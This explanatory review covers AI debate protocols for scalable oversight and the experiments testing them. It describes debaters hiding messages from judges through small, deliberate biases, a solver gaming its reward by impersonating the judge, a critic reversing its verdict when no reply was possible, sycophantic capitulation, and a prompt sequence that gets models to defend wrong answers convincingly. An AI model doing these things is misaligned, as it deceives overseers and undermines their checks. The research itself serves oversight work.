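Suppose the defender offers ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the thesis to hold. One is false, but nobody knows which. The attacker says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The defender then has to find a sub-claim whose probability is badly wrong. It will probably pick one of the nine true ones, where the attacker is off by only ten percentage points. If the defender hides the error the same way again, the attacker will probably be off by about one point in the next round. The defender gains very little, even though the attacker never found the error.

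For a code change, the attacker could say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code fails in a way that neither side can identify, the attacker can assign low probabilities to the defender's claims, and the defender can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

But a dishonest attacker can use the same tactic against a true thesis. Even if all ten sub-claims are true, the attacker can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The honest defender can prove any one of them, but this only shows that the attacker's estimate was off by ten percentage points. The attacker can therefore deny the whole thesis while making only a small error about each sub-claim.

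The guarantee for honest defenders therefore covers only *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times the highest chance of error among its sub-claims. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For the ten sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The available reward also grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest defender that loses points early can recover them when the attacker finally contradicts itself or the judge.

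If the defender can't find a stable argument for a true thesis, it may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. An honest attacker doesn't need stability to win, so the protocol should mostly err by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

The result also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The attacker's winning strategy can depend on the defender's, so the defender's has to be fixed first. The proof constructs the attacker's strategy by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which would take exponential computation. It therefore shows that a suitable attacker of limited size exists, but training would still have to find it. The bound on that size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number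 of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is over a billion.

Stability was also hard to define. An error in the definition invalidated the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### Objecting that the argument is too fragile

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It lets the attacker win without finding an error, by showing that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

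Their main example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and the defender says that 400 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 300 support it, so the defender must be lying about at least 100 of the 400. An attacker who has no idea which papers those are can check one of the 400 at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding a lie. Ten independent checks would find one at least 94% of the time.

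Now suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 50 support the claim. One lie is enough to change the result, so a random check may have only a 1/50 chance of finding it, and the attacker may have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, it can object to the argument's fragility instead:

1. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. These answers must yield the claim.
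2. The attacker calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above a limit that the rules set in advance, the defender loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, the attacker picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. The defender splits that sub-claim, and the debate continues for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge checks the last sub-claim. The defender wins if its answer was right.

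The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the sub-claims so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. With 400 supporting papers out of 600, it takes 100 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each of the 400 can have a weight of 1/100 and the sensitivity is 4. With 50 out of 99, a single error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same as the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

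The attacker picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. An attacker can't win just by claiming that an argument is fragile, because anyone can repeat the calculation. If a thesis is true and the defender has an argument within the limit whose sub-claims it can answer correctly, the defender always wins by being honest. This makes honesty each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

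Arguments that need all their premises do badly on this test. If a conclusion depends on n premises and one error is enough to overturn it, the sensitivity is n. The four-premise refutation in the code example has a sensitivity of 4, and a proof with 1,000 such steps would have one of 1,000. The same weakness makes a judge's small doubts about each premise add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many imprecise pieces of evidence.

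### How many checks are enough?

If every claim splits into q sub-claims and the debate lasts d rounds, a judge who checked everything would have to look at qᵈ claims at the bottom. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, one debate has a chance of at least 1/ρᵈ of catching a false thesis, so the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is far smaller than qᵈ when ρ is much smaller than q. The table uses 99 sub-claims per round and a sensitivity (ρ) of 4.

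| Rounds | Claims at the bottom (99ᵈ) | Average number of debates to catch a false thesis, at most (4ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 |

With three rounds, about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching a false thesis. The judge checks one claim in each, so it makes 190 checks instead of 970,299.

The rules have to limit the number of rounds as well as the sensitivity, or else require a very large number of debates. The logic example splits each claim into two that must both be true, so its sensitivity is 2 and it would pass a limit of 4. But after 20 rounds, the attacker would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending at the false claim.

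Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If even the least fragile argument for a thesis has a sensitivity of ρ in each of d rounds, any method of checking it needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. For three rounds with a sensitivity of 4, a checker that is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 58 judgements. This holds even if the attacker is honest and the checker can see the entire argument, as long as the claims at the bottom are all different.

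The proof shows that, however the checker chooses its questions, some set of errors would overturn the conclusion, and the checker has only a small chance of asking about any of them. In the case of 50 papers out of 99, a checker that reads 25 of the 50 at random will miss a single false one half the time.

The lower bound assumes that the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can ask for a judgement but can't use any knowledge of how people reach it. Li and colleagues think that progress beyond their protocol will require relaxing this assumption. Some classical results on checking computations relax it by using the computation's code, but no such code is available for human judgement.

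*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, gives a method that needs no attacker. According to Li and colleagues, it works if a computation gives the right answer even when a small share of the judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a particular kind of algebraic rule. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity. The second avoids the lower bound, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgements to follow such a rule.

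### Errors too small to challenge

If a protocol tolerates small errors, a debater can make them on purpose. In the caffeine review, nobody can say exactly how many raters would find a flaw in a study, so the rules have to allow slightly wrong estimates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a defender can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question.

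In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The defender also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win by presenting true evidence that the bridge is unsafe, selected to point towards poor maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, so an attacker looking for a contradiction has nothing to refute.

The mathematical results concern a simpler strategy in the 2024 protocol for uncertain judgements. To reveal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, the defender raises every probability estimate slightly if the answer is yes and lowers every estimate by the same amount if it is no. Each estimate stays within the tolerance, and the defender's chance of winning hardly changes.

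One biased estimate reveals almost nothing, but many together can reveal a lot. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time. A single toss barely helps us tell which. After 10,000 tosses, we would expect about 5,100 heads in the first case and 4,900 in the second, and chance usually shifts the total by only about 50. Holland and colleagues show how much information a defender can reveal. That amount likewise grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the bias, until little is left to reveal.

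With the 2024 protocol's strict tolerances, this would take a very long debate. For K = 1, the biases proven safe for the defender are below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the debate would need millions of rounds before the formula guaranteed that the transcript revealed much. A more practical protocol would have looser tolerances, which would allow larger biases and shorter debates. The formula also measures what someone could learn from the transcript, which may be more than a human judge would notice.

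Holland and colleagues propose letting the attacker challenge several rounds at once. The attacker stops the debate and claims that the defender's estimates have been drifting in one direction. The judge then collects ratings for each of the last W rounds, subtracts them from the defender's estimates, and adds up the differences. Honest errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel, while a constant bias accumulates. The judge can therefore set the threshold for the average difference a factor of √W below the threshold for a single round.

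Under this rule, an honest defender of a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. If a defender's bias is large enough for the check to reliably detect, the defender wins less than 1% of the time. Increasing W makes smaller biases detectable.

However, the check guarantees detection of every bias proven safe under the original rules only if W is more than 256. The judge must then collect over 560 times as many ratings as for a challenge to one round. Even then, a defender can choose a bias below the new threshold and reveal the information more slowly.

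Holland and colleagues say that their check limits the strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that a transcript contains no hidden information. The check looks only for a bias in one direction. If the answer was yes, a defender could raise its estimates in odd-numbered rounds and lower them in even-numbered ones, and if the answer was no, it could do the reverse. The differences would largely cancel when the judge added them up, but someone who knew the pattern could still work out the answer.

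## What happens when language models play these games?

Most of the theory of debate is about players who make the best available moves, but language models make mistakes, give in under pressure and sometimes argue against the side they are supposed to defend. In most experiments with them, two models argue and a judge decides, but neither model has to answer the other's questions. These experiments can show whether adding an opposing debater helps a weak judge, but not whether forcing a debater into a contradiction does.

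### Does an opponent help a weak judge?

Two papers from 2024 differ on whether debate between language models helps a weaker judge answer questions correctly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. The debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

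Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the strong model defends its answer without a critic. Their score gives equal weight to how well the judge evaluates correct answers and incorrect ones.

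| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and restates the condition for success as a minimum level of judge capability. This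 is still a hypothesis because so few pairings have been tested.

When the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers by refuting them with a checkable fact, such as an input on which the program fails. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy either, so the researchers left questions out. But those questions came from the weak judge, and an attacker that understood the problem might have asked better ones.

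Human judges may benefit from debate more than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though a judge questions the consultant in that format. Guessing would give 50%, so people were only moderately accurate even after the debates.

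The researchers also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a related question. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of significance. These models had less room to improve than the people did. The debaters only made statements of at most 100 words, so the experiment tests debate in general.

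### Debate against Disagreement Resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, reports that debate did clearly worse than Disagreement Resolution, a method in which two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

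| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger consultant | 64.6% |

A judge guessing at random between the two answers would be right 50% of the time, so these judges learned almost nothing from debate about which model to believe. According to the text, both interactive methods generally beat separate consultants, but in its own averages debate scores almost eight points below separate consultants.

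Disagreement Resolution doesn't make the judge much better at judging, because the models nearly always agree before the judge decides. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. With stronger judges, debate beat Disagreement Resolution by about three points. The comparison therefore counts against debate when the judge is very weak, but it provides little evidence about contradictions, because the debaters had to defend fixed answers and no rule made them answer a question or lose for contradicting themselves.

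### Training models to debate

These experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Models that won more debates also produced transcripts more useful to the judge, but the effect was small.

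In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic together on mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. It also prevented a later failure in which the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Without a critic, these remarks appeared in about 90% of the solver's solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and its accuracy fell.

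By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded, even with instructions to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Without a word limit, it soon won nearly every debate by writing at length.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress when trained to convince the judge of the right verdict. An attacker may therefore recognize that a thesis is false and still be unable to show it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that progress was slow because the judge was hard to persuade, or because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

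The judge had to decide only whether the solver's final answer was correct. A solver could contradict itself in its reasoning and still deserve to win, so this experiment too tests debate in general rather than the contradiction method.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the attacker only assigns probabilities. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, yet they describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives.

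### Questioning a model until it contradicts itself

Researchers also look for contradictions in a single model's answers, which can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Turpin and colleagues, for instance, asked a model a question about two people, gave it weak evidence, and then swapped the people's demographic details in that evidence. If the model changes its answer and its explanation doesn't say why, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

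The most direct test of questioning is by Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*. It works as follows:

1. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera."
2. A second model, the examiner, writes questions about the claim, and the examinee answers them one at a time.
3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions. The exchange lasts at most five turns.
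4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

In this example, the examinee named Hymenaeus as the Greek god of marriage and Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner concluded that the original claim was false. Examiners also rephrased their questions, broke claims into parts and asked for evidence.

Cohen and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. The examiner rejected over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. A simpler method was about as accurate when it rejected a claim, but it caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

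The value of these figures depends on how often the examinee is wrong in the first place. ChatGPT's claims were 80.9% correct on one collection, LAMA, and 45.6% correct on another, PopQA. If the examiner caught exactly 70% of false claims and exactly 80% of its rejections were right, the results for 1,000 claims would be:

| | LAMA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 134 | 381 |
| True claims rejected | 33 | 95 |
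| False claims that survive | 57 | 163 |
| Share of surviving claims that are false | 7% | 31% |

On PopQA, the examiner would reject about a fifth of all true claims, and nearly a third of the surviving claims would be false. The rates in the experiment were somewhat better than these minimums. Even so, an honest defender could lose often, and surviving the questions would prove much less about a defender that is often wrong.

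The figures also don't measure exactly how often an inconsistency marked an error. The examiner might have rejected a claim because it already had the right answer, and Cohen and colleagues counted an unclear verdict as a rejection. Some false claims may have survived because the examiner missed an inconsistency, and others because the answers were consistent. The examiner and examinee were sometimes the same model with different instructions, so they could share an error that questioning would not expose.

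A defender in AI debate would also behave differently, because it has a reason to protect its claim and the examinee had none. If the examinee had wanted to win, it could have kept repeating that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The experiment is good evidence that models from 2023 often contradicted their own mistakes when they had no reason to avoid it.

Asking useful questions was itself hard. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer 20 questions and explain its answers. One question was who was giving at a charity dinner where a Jewish guest donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers. The model wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items, then chose the Sikh guest as its answer. A program picked out statements like these and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether donating items implies giving items. It also recorded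 the answer a consistent model would give to each.

At least three people rated each question. In the best version, 45% of the attempts produced a clear question that could reveal a contradiction, with the right expected answer. 30% of the attempts produced no usable question, and most of the rest produced questions that couldn't reveal a contradiction. When a language model wrote the questions without the program's help, the best success rate was 38%.

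The program wrote better questions when the explanation had more sentences, which gives a defender another reason to say little. It wrote worse questions when asked for more at once. Across the versions of the program, the share of top-rated questions fell from 37.5% when it wrote one question to 21.7% when it wrote three. Villa and colleagues rated the questions but didn't count the errors they exposed. They used only 20 starting questions and an older model as the target, so their figures are a rough guide at best.

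### Defenders that refute themselves

Experimenters often assign one debater a wrong answer so that the judge has something to reject. This causes a problem when the model is reluctant to lie. Khan and colleagues call a response *self-defeating* if the debater admits or hints that its assigned answer is wrong.

GPT-4 did this by default when it had to defend wrong answers to abstract algebra questions, even with instructions to stick to them. Its opponent didn't need to ask anything. A sequence of four prompts almost eliminated the behaviour on these questions:

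1. Answer the question as well as you can.
2. Say what mistakes could have led to this wrong answer.
3. Pick one mistake and describe in detail what must have happened.
4. Write out the wrong solution as a confident student would.

The first prompt lets the model solve the problem honestly. The others turn lying into the more familiar task of explaining and imitating a student's mistake.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After more training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

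Self-defeating responses can make a debate protocol look better than it is. Suppose the dishonest side gives itself away in 40 of 100 debates, and the judge decides all of those correctly. In the other 60, the dishonest side argues competently and the judge is right 60% of the time, which adds 36 correct decisions. The judge's overall accuracy is 76%, but it would be only 60% against an opponent that never gave itself away. The extra 16 points come from the model's tendency to avoid lying, which an overseer can't take for granted.

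Counting contradictions would be misleading in the same way. Debaters assigned a false thesis would contradict themselves more often than debaters assigned a true one, so contradictions would seem to be an excellent sign of falsehood. But a model that had learned to deceive might contradict itself far less often.

Experimenters have tried two remedies. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one general position, because debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words. Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree, so it never had to argue for something it thought false. This avoids artificial confessions, but an experiment without determined liars can't show how well a judge would resist them.

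### Defenders that give way

A defender with a true thesis can lose by being too agreeable and accepting a false premise.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily 13 AI assistants change their stated positions. Another model played a user who talked with the assistant for five turns, in Brazilian Portuguese, about one of 38 topics. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion; in the other, the user never asked for it but argued for one side with increasing force. The researchers ran each topic with users on opposite sides and with a neutral user. They counted an assistant as *sycophantic* on a topic if its position followed the user's.

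The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. The paper's summary describes a two- to threefold increase, but these medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. Most models that seemed to have an opinion under direct questioning mirrored the user when the user argued with them. The user's skill in arguing seemed to matter only when the assistant already had an opinion.

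Most of the topics were matters of opinion, such as the death penalty or online sports betting. Only six concerned a scientific consensus, such as whether vaccines are safe. A model that agrees with everyone on matters of opinion might still reject a plain falsehood, such as the claim that 91 is prime. But many premises in a real debate are closer to opinions. For example, the claim that *every* function that receives user input must validate it is partly a judgement about good practice, and a persistent attacker might talk a defender into accepting it.

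Models can also lose right answers to problems in arithmetic. Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, had a model answer a question, had a second copy argue for a contradictory answer, and then asked the first to reconcile the two. All 21 models became less accurate, both on school mathematics problems and on a broad multiple-choice test. On the mathematics problems, some lost far more than others:

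| Model | First answer | After reconciling |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% |

The first scores are almost equal, so we can't predict from a defender's accuracy how well it will stand up to an opponent. But these losses may overstate the danger in a debate, because asking a model to reconcile two answers encourages it to find some merit in both, while a defender has instructions to defend its thesis.

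In the experiments on Disagreement Resolution, models were free to change sides. The paper's figures on their choices at each turn imply that GPT-4o gave up a right answer about 86% of the time and a wrong one about 87% of the time, so it switched to the other model's answer almost regardless of which was right. Kimi K2 gave up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time, so its changes of mind were a better sign of which answer was right.

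This matters to the judge because the defender's agreement supports a premise only if the defender is less likely to accept it when it is false. Suppose the judge initially thinks each premise is as likely to be true as false, and the defender accepts 95% of true premises and 10% of false ones. A premise the defender accepts is then about 90% likely to be true. The chance that at least one of four such premises is false is at most about 38%, so after a valid refutation the thesis is at most about 38% likely.

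If pressure makes the defender accept half of the false premises, a premise it accepts is only about 66% likely to be true. The probabilities that each of four accepted premises is false then add up to more than 100%, so the refutation puts no limit on how likely the thesis is. These acceptance rates are invented, but researchers could measure them by asking a defender whether it accepts each of a mixture of true and false premises, with and without pressure.

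### Can the judge recognise a contradiction?

de Wynter and Yuan offer some evidence about model judges from 51 debates, most of them between a person and a language model that had rules for asking, answering and conceding. Five professional annotators read the transcripts and scored the arguments. One of their questions was whether the reasons a player gave were consistent with one another and with the thesis. Four language models then answered the same questions.

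The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.6 on consistency, and Phi-3.5 scored 0.0. GPT-4o gave the same label as the annotators 81% of the time, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance because some labels are much more common than others. The annotators averaged 0.86 among themselves on the questions about arguments, but only 0.41 on who had won. People may find it easier to agree about the qualities of an argument than about the winner, which is encouraging for a rule that bases the result on contradictions.

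Models were also poor at turning their assessments into a verdict. They named a winner that didn't match their own scores 41% of the time, compared with 27% for people. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while no model did so in more than 4%.

Nobody had planted contradictions in these transcripts, so agreement with the annotators doesn't measure how many a judge would miss. The debates were also fairly short, averaging about 19 utterances. To test whether a judge can handle paraphrase and length, researchers could plant pairs of incompatible statements in different words, vary the distance between them, and count misses and false alarms. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) describes contradictions in conversation as difficult for language models to recognise and resolve. Its collection of contradictory dialogues includes explanations of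 where each contradiction lies, which is the kind of material researchers would need for such a test.

A judge can also fail to act on a visible contradiction. In one experiment with competition mathematics problems, a critic learned to agree at first that a solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions during training. Its task was to assess the solution, not the critic's consistency, so the experiment doesn't show that it overlooked the change. But if debaters are to lose for contradicting themselves, the judge has to be told to penalize contradictions.

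Small changes to those instructions can greatly change a model's verdicts. When GPT-3.5 judged solutions to abstract algebra problems, replacing "think about" with "think thoroughly through" reduced its correct verdicts from seven out of eight to two. Eight cases are too few to measure the effect, and newer models may be less sensitive, but a test of contradiction detection should try more than one wording.

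### Rewarding an attacker for contradictions

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained language models on debates in which a debater wins by getting its opponent to contradict itself. Among the closest experiments, Cohen and colleagues had one model question another but trained neither, while Kenton and colleagues trained both sides but based the reward on the judge's verdict on the answer.

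An older experiment did reward contradictions, though not in a debate. *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (2021) describes an attempt to train prompts to make the chatbot BlenderBot behave badly, including by contradicting itself. A classifier trained on 27,000 examples identified the contradictions. Reinforcement learning increased the reward, but training wasn't very stable, and the prompts did only slightly better on the conversations the researchers cared about.

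The researchers thought that inconsistency gives a subtler training signal than rudeness or unsafe content. Recognising a contradiction, unlike recognising an insult, requires knowing what the speaker said earlier. BlenderBot couldn't handle long conversations, so the researchers had to cut the history to three utterances, which removed many of the statements a later one might contradict. Current models can read far longer transcripts, so this should be less of a problem now.

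*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) presents a method that trains a model with arguments against its own answers. The model answers a question, argues against that answer in a separate context, then rules on the argument and answers again. It is trained only on the turns in which it answers, and is rewarded for matching a known correct answer. The opposing argument earns no reward, even if it exposes a contradiction. The method also needs an answer key, which an overseer in AI debate wouldn't have.
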